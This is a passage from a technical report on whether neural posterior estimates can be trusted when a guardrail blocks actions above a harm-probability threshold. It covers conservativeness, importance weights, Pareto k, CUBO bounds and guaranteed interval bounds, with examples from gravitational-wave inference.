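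### A conservative network can understate harm

Like the coverage measures it builds on, this definition of conservative allows errors on different queries to cancel. Suppose a network in the worked example always returns the right mean, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for readings between 1.5 and 2.5 and 0.8 for all others. The correct standard deviation is always 0.707, so the network's posterior is too narrow for about a tenth of readings and too wide for the rest. Its 95% regions contain θ 96% of the time, and its coverage is at least nominal at every level from 5% to 95%, the range the experiments tested. The network is also almost exactly balanced. But at x = 2 it still gives a harm probability of 2.3% instead of 7.9%.

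A posterior can understate the probability of harm even when it is too wide at the reading in question. Balancing and the Bayesian networks both make the posterior more conservative by keeping it close to the prior, but the prior may itself give harm a low probability. In the worked example, it gives θ > 2 a probability of only 2.3%. Suppose a network treats the instrument's noise variance as 3 instead of 1 and is otherwise exact. At x = 2, it returns a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.866. The network is conservative at every level, and its 95% regions contain θ 96.8% of the time. But at this reading it gives harm a probability of 4.2%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action.

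In that case, the centre of the posterior had moved away from the harmful values, but widening the posterior can have the same effect even if its centre doesn't move. Suppose harm occurs only when θ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, as with a machine that vibrates dangerously near one speed. The table shows three posteriors with mean 1.

| Posterior | Standard deviation | Probability that θ is between 0.9 and 1.1 | Decision at a 5% threshold |
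|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow network | 0.5 | 15.9% | Block |
| True posterior | 0.707 | 11.2% | Block |
| Widened posterior | 2 | 4.0% | Allow |

The overconfident posterior errs on the safe side here. The widened posterior leads to the wrong decision because it spreads most of its probability over harmless values, even though its 95% region would almost never miss θ.

The effect of widening depends on where the harmful values lie. For a narrow band at distance a from the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the harm probability is roughly proportional to exp(−a²/(2σ²))/σ. This increases with σ until σ equals a and then decreases, so widening can make a guardrail more cautious up to that point and less cautious beyond it.

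The definition also depends on how the user writes the parameter. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* gives the example of a standard Gaussian θ, whose smallest 95% region runs from about −1.95 to 1.95. The smallest 95% region for exp(θ) runs from 0.03 to 5.23, which corresponds to θ between about −3.5 and 1.65. The two regions contain different values of θ, so a posterior can be conservative in one form and overconfident in the other. A harm probability does not depend on the form, because the harmful event is the same in both.

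### What caution about harm requires

A posterior q that differs from the true posterior must understate the probability of some event, so it cannot be conservative about every event. If q overstates the probability of an event, it understates the probability that the event does not occur, since the two add up to one.

A correction has to be conservative about a designated harmful event H. For the query at hand, it must produce a number U with

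U ≥ P(H)

where P(H) is the probability of H under the true posterior. If U is the harm probability Q(H) under a corrected posterior q, the condition is the same as requiring E_q[p/q | H] ≤ 1. For the widened posterior in the table, this average is 2.8.

When harm means exceeding a limit and the limit may change, q must give every upper tail at least as much probability as p does. Moving q's centre upwards can achieve this, but widening q alone cannot, because it lowers the probability of upper tails that start below the centre.

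Setting U to 100% always satisfies the inequality but blocks every action. A useful correction must also bring U below the threshold when the action is safe. The thesis argues that conservativeness should hold for the particular observation, but that such guarantees are probably unrealistic.

### Bounds over a class of priors

Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, describe a calculation that does produce an upper limit for a chosen event. It deals with uncertainty about the prior. The user specifies a lower function l(θ) and an upper function u(θ), and considers every prior proportional to some function between them. This set is called a density ratio class. The highest probability that any prior in the class gives to H is

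∫_H u(θ) dθ / (∫_H u(θ) dθ + ∫_not H l(θ) dθ)

The worst prior follows u inside H and l outside it. Bayes' rule multiplies both u and l by the likelihood, so the same formula gives the highest posterior probability of H.

In the worked example, if l is the original prior density and u is twice that density, the posterior probability that θ exceeds 2 lies between 4.1% and 14.6%, depending on the prior. If the harmful values of θ are instead those between 0.9 and 1.1, the upper limit on the probability of harm is 20.2%. Both upper limits are cautious because each uses the worst prior for its own set of harmful values.

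When only a simulator is available, Wang and colleagues train one network with the normalized lower function as the prior and another with the normalized upper function. They use both networks' densities to estimate the relative size of the two functions after updating. This takes about twice the work of an ordinary analysis.

The resulting limits are approximate because errors in the networks carry over into them. Putting the narrow network's 2.3% into the calculation above gives an upper limit of 4.4%, which is below the 5% threshold and below even the 7.9% that exact inference gives under the original prior.

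One of their examples fits a Poisson model to the counts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. When the analysis used the sample mean, the lower and upper functions for the posterior were close together. When it used only the sample variance, which fits poorly with the priors, they were far apart, so the choice of prior mattered more. Calibration plots suggested that the functions were also less trustworthy in this case, because one of the two networks was unreliable even though the training settings were the same.

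The same formula could limit inference error if the user knew how much p/q varies. If its largest value over all θ is at most M times its smallest, then

P(H) ≤ M × Q(H) / (M × Q(H) + 1 − Q(H))

To certify a risk below 5% from a reported 2.3%, M would have to be less than about 2.3. No finite M exists for the narrow network, just as no finite cap on p/q exists for it. A user who can evaluate the joint density can at least compute p/q, up to an unknown constant, at any parameter value.

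## Importance weights as a check on each query

Anyone who can evaluate the joint density can check a network's posterior, q, on the query itself, without simulating other cases. Importance sampling draws parameter values from q and weights each one by how often the true posterior would produce it relative to q. The weights correct the harm probability and indicate how much correction q needed. However, they can only correct q where it produces draws, so they can miss a harmful region entirely.

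### From weights to a corrected harm probability

The importance weight of a draw θ is

w(θ) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / q(θ | x)

By Bayes' rule, the numerator equals p(x) × p(θ | x), so the weight is the density ratio p/q multiplied by the unknown evidence. If q is positive wherever the true posterior is, averaging over draws from q gives

E_q[w] = p(x)

E_q[w × 1_H] = p(x) × P(H)

Dividing the second line by the first cancels the evidence and leaves the harm probability. With n draws, the user replaces both averages with sums:

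P(H) ≈ Σ wᵢ 1_H(θᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

The bias of this self-normalized estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The plain average of the weights is an unbiased estimate of the evidence.

In the worked example, the weight is 0.073 × exp((θ − 1)²). A draw at θ = 2 counts 2.7 times as much as a draw at θ = 1, and a draw at θ = 3 counts 55 times as much. Of 1,000 draws from the narrow network, about 23 exceed 2, so the unweighted harm probability is 2.3%. Weighting raises their share to about 7.9%, with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000 draws, the typical error falls to about 0.6 percentage points, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold would correctly block the action.

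Some runs are much less accurate because the weights have infinite variance, for the same reason that χ²(p || q) is infinite. About 3% of runs with 1,000 draws include a value above θ = 3, and one such draw adds at least three points to the harm estimate.

The usual summary of how uneven the weights are is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size n_eff equals n when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single draw dominates. The ratio ε = n_eff/n is the sample efficiency, which tends to 1/(1 + χ²(p || q)) as the number of draws grows. The estimated standard error of the log evidence is √((1 − ε)/(nε)). With 100,000 draws and an efficiency of 10%, this is about 0.01 nats.

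For the narrow network, the efficiency tends to zero as the number of draws grows, but too slowly for anyone to notice. It is typically about 70% with 1,000 draws and 50% with a million, and falling to 10% would take more than 10¹³⁰ draws.

### Pareto smoothing and the tail statistic k

A few very large weights can dominate the estimate even in ordinary problems. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, used two exponential distributions whose scales differ by a factor of three. The weights had infinite variance, and the estimated average weight still made large jumps after 100,000 draws. Their method stabilizes the largest weights and measures how heavy the tail is:

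1. Take the M largest of the n weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. For positive k, the probability that a weight exceeds a large value t falls roughly as t^(−1/k), so a larger k means a heavier tail.
3. Replace the M weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution.
4. Reduce any new weight that exceeds the largest original one to that value.
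5. Warn the user if the fitted k is above 0.7.

Below k = 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the central limit theorem applies. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite, but Vehtari and colleagues found in simulations that the smoothed estimates still converge at a useful rate. The 0.7 threshold comes largely from these simulations, in which convergence above 0.7 was too slow to be practical.

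Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, used k to test approximate posteriors. They define k as the reciprocal of the highest order α for which the average E_q[(p/q)^α] stays finite. The same average appears in Atar and colleagues' bounds on the harm probability, so k determines which of those bounds are finite but not how large they are.

In the worked example, the average is finite for every order below 2, so k is exactly 0.5. An estimate of k from 10,000 draws uses the 300 largest weights and would vary around 0.5 by roughly 0.1, so the check almost always passes even though the weights have infinite variance. Passing is reasonable here because the reweighted harm probability is close to 7.9%, but the pass does not apply to the network's original 2.3%.

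The table shows how much these two judgements can differ. The true harm probability is 7.9% in every row. For a Gaussian whose mean is correct but whose spread is too small, k is 1 − σ_q²/σ_p².

| Network's posterior at x = 2 | Reported harm probability | k | Efficiency with unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.8 | 10.6% | Below 0 | 98% |
| Mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.707 | 4.5% | 0 | 92% |
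| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.6 | 4.8% | 0.28 | 92% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.5 | 0% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.39 | 0.5% | 0.7 | 0% |

The network's reported harm probability could be as low as 0.5% before k reached the warning threshold. Yao and colleagues nevertheless consider q close enough to the true posterior when k is below 0.7, though they also recommend reweighting. Huggins and colleagues dispute that a low k shows q is close enough, and use k only to decide whether importance sampling will work. In one of their comparisons, an approximation with k = 0.40 was less accurate than another with k = 0.55. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) similarly found no clear relationship between k and prediction error in a study of regression methods. A guardrail that computes k should therefore act on the reweighted probability.

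Smoothing can introduce a small error in the wrong direction. The new weights can't exceed the largest original one, so the method may underestimate a tail that the draws have barely reached, and in the worked example the harmful region is one of the tails. Vehtari and colleagues also suggest computing k separately for each quantity of interest, but for a yes-or-no event such as harm, their formula only multiplies the weights inside H by √2, so computing k separately adds little.

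### Gravitational waves

The leading real application is in gravitational-wave astronomy, where the likelihood has a known formula but is slow to evaluate. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, applied importance sampling to DINGO, a network for inferring the 15 parameters of a black-hole merger, such as the black holes' masses, spins and position in the sky. The network had trouble with one parameter, the phase of the wave, so they drew it separately by evaluating the likelihood on a grid of 5,001 values.

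They first compared the results with MCMC on two real signals. For the harder one, GW151012, the network's distributions for individual parameters differed from MCMC's by an average of 0.009 nats in Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Reweighting reduced this to 0.0007 nats. The sample efficiency was 12.5% for this signal and 28.8% for the other.

They then analysed 42 detected mergers with two physical models of the signal, taking 100,000 draws per event. The median efficiency was 10.9% with the faster model and 4.4% with the slower one. Reweighting took under an hour per event with the faster model and about ten hours with the slower one, on 64 processor cores and a graphics processor. Standard samplers would have needed several months per event with the slower model.

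Some events had very low efficiencies. GW200129 had 0.1% with one model and 0.4% with the other. Its recording contains a burst of detector noise, and neither model may describe the signal well. GW200322 had efficiencies of 0.0% and 0.1%, and may be just a noise fluctuation. Dax and colleagues also constructed artificial data for which the network returned almost the same posterior as for a real signal. The efficiency was 0.006% for the artificial data, compared with 1.48% for the real data with the same type of network. The low efficiencies flagged these cases even though the network's output alone gave no sign of trouble.

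A low efficiency can also be a false alarm. It reflects errors in all 15 parameters together, and Dax and colleagues found that the distributions of individual parameters were often still accurate. If harm depended on only one parameter, the network's harm probability might be accurate too.

Later systems have extended the method, but high efficiency is still not routine. In *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) trained one network to handle different combinations of detectors and frequency ranges. Its median efficiency was 4.2% on 48 real events, compared with 1.4% for a less flexible network on the 30 events it could analyse. On simulated signals, the median fell from 26.9% with one detector to 3.3% with three, because more data make the posterior narrower and harder to learn.

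Kofler and colleagues also report that the 2022 study had an incorrect factor in its likelihood, which probably lowered its efficiencies. Importance sampling moves the draws towards the posterior defined by the formula the user programmed, so it cannot correct for misspecification such as the biased instrument in the worked example.

*labrador* (Roulet, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that takes less computation to train. Its coverage was almost perfect for every parameter when averaged over simulated signals, but the median efficiency was only 1%, and a few percent of signals had efficiencies below 0.01%. The weights revealed errors that the averaged calibration test had missed. After reweighting, the results for real events agreed very well with those from nested sampling, a slow standard method, although they were noisy for the roughly 10% of events with the lowest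 efficiencies. Reweighting also slows sampling. One processor core could produce more than 5,000 unweighted draws per second but only 800 weighted ones, and it typically needed two minutes to reach an effective sample size of 1,000.

Importance sampling is especially difficult when the data are precise. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) applies DINGO to simulated signals for LISA, a planned space-based detector. The sampling efficiency was 50% for a relatively weak signal, 12% for a stronger one and 0.05% for the strongest, where random noise dominated the corrected posterior.

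According to Kofler and colleagues, the standard requirement in gravitational-wave research is 5,000 effective draws. That is plenty for a credible interval, but if the probability of harm is 0.1%, only about five of those draws would be harmful.

### A harmful mode that q never samples

Suppose the true posterior for some query has two separate peaks, or modes. The main one holds 90% of the probability and is harmless, while the other holds 10% and lies entirely in the harmful region H. The network reproduces the main mode exactly but gives the second one no probability at all:

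p(θ | x) = 0.9 × q(θ | x) + 0.1 × m(θ)

Here m is the distribution of θ within the second mode. Every draw from q lands in the main mode, where p/q is 0.9, so every weight equals 0.9 × p(x). The effective sample size is 100%, the estimated standard error of the log evidence is zero, and the weights have no heavy tail to raise k. The estimated harm probability is also zero, although the true one is 10%.

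The evidence estimate is 10% too low, but the user has no correct value to compare it with. The hidden inference gap is

KL(q || p) = −log 0.9 = 0.105 nats

This is the worst case for a reported probability of zero, because the earlier limit, 1 − exp(−KL(q || p)), is exactly 10%. More draws don't help, and a bound that a user computes from the second moment of the same weights would miss the mode too.

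Papers that use the method usually state the condition that this example violates. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states that the estimates converge provided that q covers the support of the true posterior, meaning every region where the posterior has positive density. But satisfying this condition is not enough in practice. Suppose q gives the harmful mode a probability of one in a million. The estimates now converge in theory, and the weights have an upper limit. With 100,000 draws, however, there is a 90% chance that none lands in the mode, and the user again sees nearly equal weights and an estimated harm probability of zero. If one draw lands there, it carries about 53% of the total weight, and the effective sample size drops to less than four. The user would need about three million draws for a 95% chance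 of seeing the mode at least once.

Dax and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their supplement. When the draws miss a thin tail of q, both the evidence estimate and its estimated error come out too low. They recommend plotting the evidence estimate against the number of draws, because a sudden jump means the draws have reached a region that q underweights. In the example where q puts no probability on the second mode, the plot would be perfectly flat and would not reveal the missing mode.

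### Training objectives and wider proposals

The training objective affects how likely q is to miss a mode. Training on the ELBO barely penalizes a missed mode, since KL(q || p) is only 0.105 nats here. Training on simulated pairs penalizes it heavily, because KL(p || q) is infinite if q gives the second mode no probability, and is still about 1.06 nats for this query if q gives it a probability of one in a million. On this basis, Dax and colleagues claim that their results come with guarantees "that ensure secondary modes are not missed".

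This claim is too strong for a trained network, because the guarantee applies to the exact average over all simulated data, whereas training uses a finite sample. Suppose data like those in this query arise once in 100,000 simulations. A training set of a million pairs would contain about ten similar cases, and on average only one of them would have its parameter in the harmful mode. There is a 37% chance that none would, and the training loss would then contain no direct penalty for ignoring the mode.

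Another remedy is a defensive proposal, which is wider than q because it takes most draws from q and a fixed share from the prior. Picchini uses such mixtures when generating training data, so that a first approximation concentrated on one mode does not exclude the others. If the prior's share is 10%, no weight can exceed ten times the maximum likelihood, because the denominator is at least a tenth of the prior density. In the worked example, the 10% share makes the variance of the weights finite, and the efficiency settles at about 76% instead of falling to zero.

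A defensive proposal would also find the second mode if the prior gave that region a reasonable probability. If 1% of the prior's mass were there, about 100 of 100,000 draws would land in it. But if a mode is a tenth as wide as a uniform prior in each of 15 parameters, it occupies 10⁻¹⁵ of the prior's volume, and no feasible number of prior draws would find it. Widening q has the same problem in many dimensions, and it lowers the efficiency everywhere else.

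Knowledge of the problem can reduce the risk of missing a mode. Certain configurations of a merging pair produce similar signals, so Roulet and colleagues fold the parameter space to place the corresponding modes on top of one another. The network learns the combined mode, and a classifier then assigns each draw to one of the original configurations. This protects against missing a mode only if the researchers can predict its location.

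A different sampler can partly check whether the network has missed part of the posterior. Dax and colleagues ran such a check after nested sampling gave slightly higher evidence values than DINGO. For GW151012, they trained a new proposal on the nested sampling draws and reweighted its samples, which gave a log evidence of −16412.89, almost identical to DINGO's −16412.88. They consider this an indication rather than proof that DINGO covered the whole posterior, because both methods could have missed the same region.

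To rule out a missed mode, the user would need an upper bound on the evidence. For instance, if the log evidence is at most 0.02 nats above the log of the average weight under q, the regions that q leaves out could hold at most about 2% of the posterior.

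## Computable bounds on the distance to the true posterior

An upper bound on the evidence immediately gives an upper bound on the inference gap. The gap is the log evidence minus the ELBO, so if the log evidence is at most B, then

KL(q || p) ≤ B − ELBO

*Variational Inference via χ-Upper Bound Minimization* (2016) proposed an upper bound on the log evidence, called CUBO. Huggins and colleagues combined it with the ELBO to bound the errors in a posterior's means and standard deviations. Their bounds are correct, but they contain expectations that a user can only estimate from samples, and an estimate can be far below the true value. Interval methods for probabilistic programs give guaranteed bounds without sampling, but so far only for small models.

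### Bounding the evidence from above

The CUBO uses the importance weights w from the previous section. For any order α above 1,

CUBO_α = (1/α) log E_q[w^α]

Jensen's inequality gives E_q[w^α] ≥ (E_q[w])^α. Since E_q[w] is the evidence, CUBO_α is at least the log evidence. The two are equal at α = 1, and CUBO_α never decreases as α increases.

Each weight is the evidence times p/q, so the CUBO exceeds the log evidence by (1/α) log E_q[(p/q)^α]. Up to a constant factor, this excess is the Rényi divergence:

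D_α(p || q) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_q[(p/q)^α]

The user does not know the log evidence but can replace it with the ELBO, which is never larger:

D_α(p || q) ≤ (α/(α − 1)) × (CUBO_α − ELBO)

Huggins and colleagues mostly use order 2, where the factor is 2 and D₂ equals log(1 + χ²(p || q)). The ELBO may come from any distribution, because every ELBO is a lower bound on the same log evidence. A user can therefore fit a second approximation to the same data to tighten the bound.

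If the network in the worked example had returned a standard deviation of 0.6, the exact CUBO₂ would be −2.225 and the ELBO −2.290, so D₂ could be at most 0.130. Its actual value would be 0.082.

### From a divergence to means and standard deviations

Like a small KL(q || p), a small D₂ does not by itself make the posterior mean accurate. Huggins and colleagues therefore also take account of how widely q is spread, which they measure by

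C_r = 2 × min over θ₀ of (E_q[|θ − θ₀|^r])^(1/r)

They then prove limits on two versions of the Wasserstein distance. W₁ averages how far probability mass has to move, and W₂ takes the root mean square:

W₁ ≤ C₂ × √χ²(p || q)

W₂ ≤ C₄ × (χ²(p || q))^(1/4)

For the mean, the square root comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The error in the mean is E_q[(p/q − 1)(θ − θ₀)], where θ₀ is the mean of q. The inequality bounds this error by √χ²(p || q) times the standard deviation of q.

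The means of p and q differ by at most W₁, and their standard deviations differ by at most W₂. When the network's standard deviation is 0.6, the limit on D₂ puts the true mean within 0.45 of the network's mean and the true standard deviation within 0.96 of the network's. The network's mean is exact, and its standard deviation is off by 0.107. Much of the gap between these limits and the actual errors comes from the fourth root in the limit on W₂, because χ² has to fall by a factor of 10,000 to reduce that limit by a factor of 10.

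### The workflow and its results

Huggins and colleagues designed their workflow for an approximation fitted to a single data set:

1. Choose a family of approximations with heavy tails, so that D₂ is finite. The default is a product of Student's t distributions with 40 degrees of freedom.
2. Fit q by minimizing CUBO₂.
3. Compute the Pareto statistic k from the importance weights. If it exceeds 0.7, change the family or rewrite the model, and return to step 2.
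4. Fit a second distribution by maximizing the ELBO.
5. Estimate CUBO₂ and the ELBO from draws, and compute the limits on D₂ and W₂.
6. If both limits are very small, use q as it is. If they are moderate, reweight its draws. If they are large, change the family or the model and start again.

They suggest 0.01 as a very small value of D₂ and 4.6 as the upper end of the moderate range. A user with a trained network already has q and could start at step 3.

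They tested the workflow on two models. One estimates the effects of a treatment at eight schools and has ten parameters. The other is a regression with two strongly correlated parameters and 25 observations. The table compares the limits with the actual errors of q before reweighting.

| Approximation | Limit on D₂ | k | Limit on W₂ | Error in means | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
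| Schools, original form | 14 | 0.88 | 983 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Schools, rewritten, 40 degrees of freedom | 1.6 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Schools, rewritten, 8 degrees of freedom | 3.8 | 0.40 | 29 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Regression, independent parameters, fitted by ELBO | 8.7 | 0.92 | 4.4 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Regression, independent parameters, fitted by CUBO | 4.9 | 0.34 | 8.4 | under 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Regression, correlated parameters, fitted by ELBO | 0.006 | −0.93 | 0.39 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

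The bounds on D₂ distinguished good approximations from bad ones better than k did. The W₂ bounds, however, are very loose. For the better rewritten schools model, the bound of 15 is about a hundred times the actual error in the means and exceeds 9.7, the largest posterior standard deviation in any direction. Only the last approximation in the table, which is almost exact, has a W₂ bound well below the spread of its posterior (0.93).

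To bound a harm probability, the user can skip the Wasserstein distances and put the limit on D₂ into the earlier inequality for χ². If the reported harm probability is 1%, a D₂ of at most 0.006 limits the true probability to 1.8%, which a guardrail could use. A D₂ of at most 1.6 limits it only to 21%. These figures assume that the limits on D₂ are correct, but steps 3 to 5 rely on estimates.

### Finite estimates of an infinite bound

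For the narrow network in the worked example, χ²(p || q) and CUBO₂ are both infinite, so the upper bound is valid but useless. An estimate of CUBO₂ from draws is still always finite, because any finite sample has a finite average. The estimate is typically about −2.07 with 1,000 draws and about −1.90 with a million. With 1,000 draws, the reported limit on D₂ is about 0.6, although D₂ is infinite. Since k is 0.5 here, the check in step 3 would usually pass.

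The reported limit on D₂ is false, but the conclusions drawn from it happen to be true in this case. The log evidence, −2.27, is below −2.07, and the errors in the mean and standard deviation are within their limits of about 0.9 and 1.2.

A narrower posterior can produce a false limit on the harm probability itself. Suppose the network returns a standard deviation of 0.39, for which k is just under 0.7, and harm begins at θ = 3. In a typical run with 1,000 draws, the estimated limit on D₂ is about 1.5, and the resulting limit on the harm probability is 0.07%, while the true probability is 0.23%. The limit would be false in more than 90% of such runs.

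An order of 1.5 would keep the CUBO finite, at −2.15 for the original narrow network, but choosing a safe order again requires knowing the tails of p, which are unknown.

Even when the CUBO is finite, estimates of it are too low on average because they use the logarithm of a sample average. *TUBE* (2026), a paper on evidence bounds for diffusion language models, points out that the expected estimate can therefore fall below the log evidence. According to the paper, a related method called SPG leaves this bias uncorrected. Replacing the logarithm with a straight line that lies above it would restore the bound in expectation, but the bound would be looser and a particular estimate could still be too low.

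The missed mode from the previous section shows how badly a single estimate can fail. When q gives the harmful mode a probability of one in a million, the exact CUBO₂ is 4.6 nats above the log evidence. But 100,000 draws from q usually miss the mode, and the CUBO and ELBO estimates are then both 0.105 nats below the log evidence, so the CUBO estimate is not an upper bound. Because the two estimates are equal, the reported limit on D₂ is zero.

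Huggins and colleagues suggest using concentration inequalities to turn the estimates into limits that hold with high probability. These inequalities require some control over rare large weights, such as a known cap. The defensive proposal from the previous section, which takes 10% of its draws from the prior, caps the weights at ten times the maximum value of the likelihood. In the worked example, the cap is 3.99, and with a million draws Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of about −2.22 on the log evidence, with 95% confidence over the draws. This limit implies that the narrow network's inference gap is at most 0.14 nats and the true harm probability is at most about 20%.

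This bound is valid but quickly becomes impractical to compute, because the number of draws grows with the square of the ratio of the maximum likelihood to the evidence. That ratio is 3.8 here. At a ratio of 10,000, the same relative precision would take about seven trillion draws.

### What changes with more parameters

Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, studied how these estimates behave with finite samples. When the weights have heavy tails, most sample averages fall below the true average, even though the estimator is unbiased. In their simulations with k above 0.7, the average of a million draws was still typically far too low.

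Squaring the weights doubles their tail index k. Dhaka and colleagues therefore conclude that an estimated divergence of order α becomes unreliable when max(1, α) × k exceeds 0.7. For the order-2 quantities in the workflow, the threshold for k should be 0.35 instead of 0.7. Both approximations of the rewritten schools model passed the original test but fail this stricter one, with k at 0.55 and 0.40. The CUBO-fitted regression passes narrowly at 0.34. The limits reported for the schools model are loose, but they are not certificates because they are estimates that may be too low.

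Taking more draws is rarely a solution. Dhaka and colleagues cite a result that the required sample size grows roughly as exp(k/(1 − k)²), where k is the tail index. At k = 0.8, this expression is about 500 million.

The problem gets worse in higher dimensions because q and p tend to overlap less as parameters are added. Dhaka and colleagues used Gaussians with independent parameters to approximate Gaussians with up to 50 correlated parameters. The bias and variance of the estimated χ² divergence rose sharply with the number of parameters, while those of the estimated KL(q || p) rose only moderately. This happened even though they computed the best approximations exactly, without optimization noise.

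On other models, they could not get the χ² optimization in step 2 to converge reliably even with about ten parameters, although they started it from the solution that minimizes KL(q || p) and used 200 draws per step, compared with 10 for KL(q || p). For problems with more than a few parameters, they recommend minimizing KL(q || p) and then reweighting. This often improves the approximation, but it does not give the upper bound on the evidence that a certificate requires.

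### Stein discrepancies

A kernel Stein discrepancy measures the distance between q and p without using the evidence, because it relies on the derivative of log p(θ | x) with respect to θ, which the evidence does not affect. For any suitable function f, the average of f′(θ) + f(θ) × (d/dθ) log p(θ | x) is zero under the true posterior. In the worked example, the derivative is −2(θ − 1), and with f(θ) = θ − 1 the average under the narrow network is 0.5 instead of zero. The discrepancy is the largest such average over a family of functions defined by a kernel, and draws from q are enough to estimate it. Huggins and colleagues note that turning the discrepancy into a limit on the Wasserstein distance requires facts about the posterior that are usually unavailable without further analysis of the model. The discrepancy also fails to detect a well-separated missing mode, because p and q then differ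 in the main mode only by a constant factor, which disappears from the derivative of the logarithm.

### Enclosing a posterior probability with certainty

A probabilistic program describes a model as code that draws random numbers and compares the result with data. Each run gets a weight according to how well it fits the data, and the weighted outputs form the posterior. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, replace random runs with calculations on whole intervals:

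1. Divide the possible random draws into boxes that together cover every case.
2. Run the program on each box with interval arithmetic, in which, for example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. This gives an interval for the output and another for the weight.
3. For a lower limit on the total weight of harmful runs, take the boxes whose outputs are all harmful, and add up each box's probability times its smallest weight.
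4. For an upper limit, take every box that could contain a harmful output, and use its largest weight.

Let L_H and U_H be these two limits, and let L_N and U_N be the corresponding limits for harmless outputs. The posterior probability of harm then satisfies

L_H / (L_H + U_N) ≤ P(H) ≤ U_H / (U_H + L_N)

In the worked example, we can divide the range of θ from −2 to 4 into twelve intervals of width 0.5 and treat each tail as one more interval. These 14 intervals bound the harm probability between 5.4% and 10.7%. This proves that the network's 2.3% is wrong and that a guardrail with a 5% threshold should block the action. Making the twelve intervals a tenth as wide narrows the range to 7.6–8.1%. The calculation does not use q, so errors in the network cannot affect it.

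Beutner and colleagues prove that the limits always enclose the exact answer and that, under mild conditions, smaller boxes bring them arbitrarily close to it. One condition restricts how often a program can reuse a random value, because interval arithmetic treats each use as unrelated to the others. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1. An upper limit can be infinite if the weight is unbounded on some box.

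Their tool, GuBPI, exposed a faulty sampler in the software Pyro. In the test program, a lost pedestrian starts up to 3 km from home and takes random steps of up to 1 km in either direction until they get there. A step counter shows they walked about 1.1 km in total, and the program infers the starting point. Two standard methods, importance sampling and Pyro's version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a form of MCMC), gave clearly different answers. Only the importance sampling results fell within GuBPI's bounds. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, trace the error to what appears to be an undocumented assumption in Pyro that every run draws the same number of random values.

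GuBPI's bounds also conflicted with those from an earlier tool for bounding probabilities. For one query, the earlier tool gave a range of 55% to 56%, while GuBPI gave 0.03% to 0.04%. Where Beutner and colleagues checked such conflicts with a million simulated runs, the results agreed with GuBPI's bounds.

The running times are reasonable for small programs. On 18 benchmark queries, GuBPI took between 0.2 and 124 seconds, and most of its ranges were narrower than a tenth of a percentage point. A mixture of two Gaussians took 39 seconds. MCMC usually finds only one of that model's two modes, but GuBPI accounts for both because its boxes cover the whole space. Six programs with unbounded loops or recursion took between 21 and 192 seconds. For these, GuBPI follows the program to a fixed depth and bounds everything after that with a cruder interval.

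These are textbook-sized programs, and the pedestrian example is only a few lines long. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of random draws, so dividing each of 15 parameters into 14 intervals would produce more than 10¹⁷ boxes. Branches also multiply the work, and GuBPI could not finish some benchmark programs with many conditionals. Beutner and colleagues expect GuBPI to be most useful for testing inference software on small cases. GuBPI could also check an amortized network before deployment, on simplified versions of the real model.

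Zaiser and colleagues developed a different method for programs with loops whose variables are all whole numbers. In one of their examples, someone throws a die until it shows a 6, and every throw is even. The probability that the first five throws are all 2s or 4s, so that the loop is still running, is 1/243. The probability that the first throw was a 6 is at most 67.5%, if this remainder is all assigned to that outcome, and at least 65.9%, if it is all assigned to the others. The exact answer is two thirds. Each further throw divides the remainder by three.

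This simple method bounds probabilities for any program in Zaiser and colleagues' language. Their second method searches for a bound that shrinks geometrically as the outcome grows. Such a bound also limits averages and the probabilities of extreme outcomes. It does not exist for every program, but they found one for most of the examples in the literature.

They suggest using guaranteed bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, which is close to what a guardrail needs. But their language excludes continuous distributions, so it could not express the worked example. Finding a geometric bound also requires solving a system of polynomial inequalities, which becomes impractical for very large programs.

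## Consistency checks that need no reference posterior

Guaranteed bounds are unavailable for most realistic models, but an exact posterior satisfies equations that a user can test with little computation. If a network's output violates one of them, the user can tell that it is wrong without knowing the true posterior. However, a wrong posterior can satisfy the same equations.

### The same evidence at every parameter value

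Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

p(x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(θ | x)

The left side does not contain θ, so the ratio on the right has the same value at every θ. *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) calls this the self-consistency criterion. When q replaces the true posterior, the ratio is the importance weight, and any variation in it across θ means that q is wrong.

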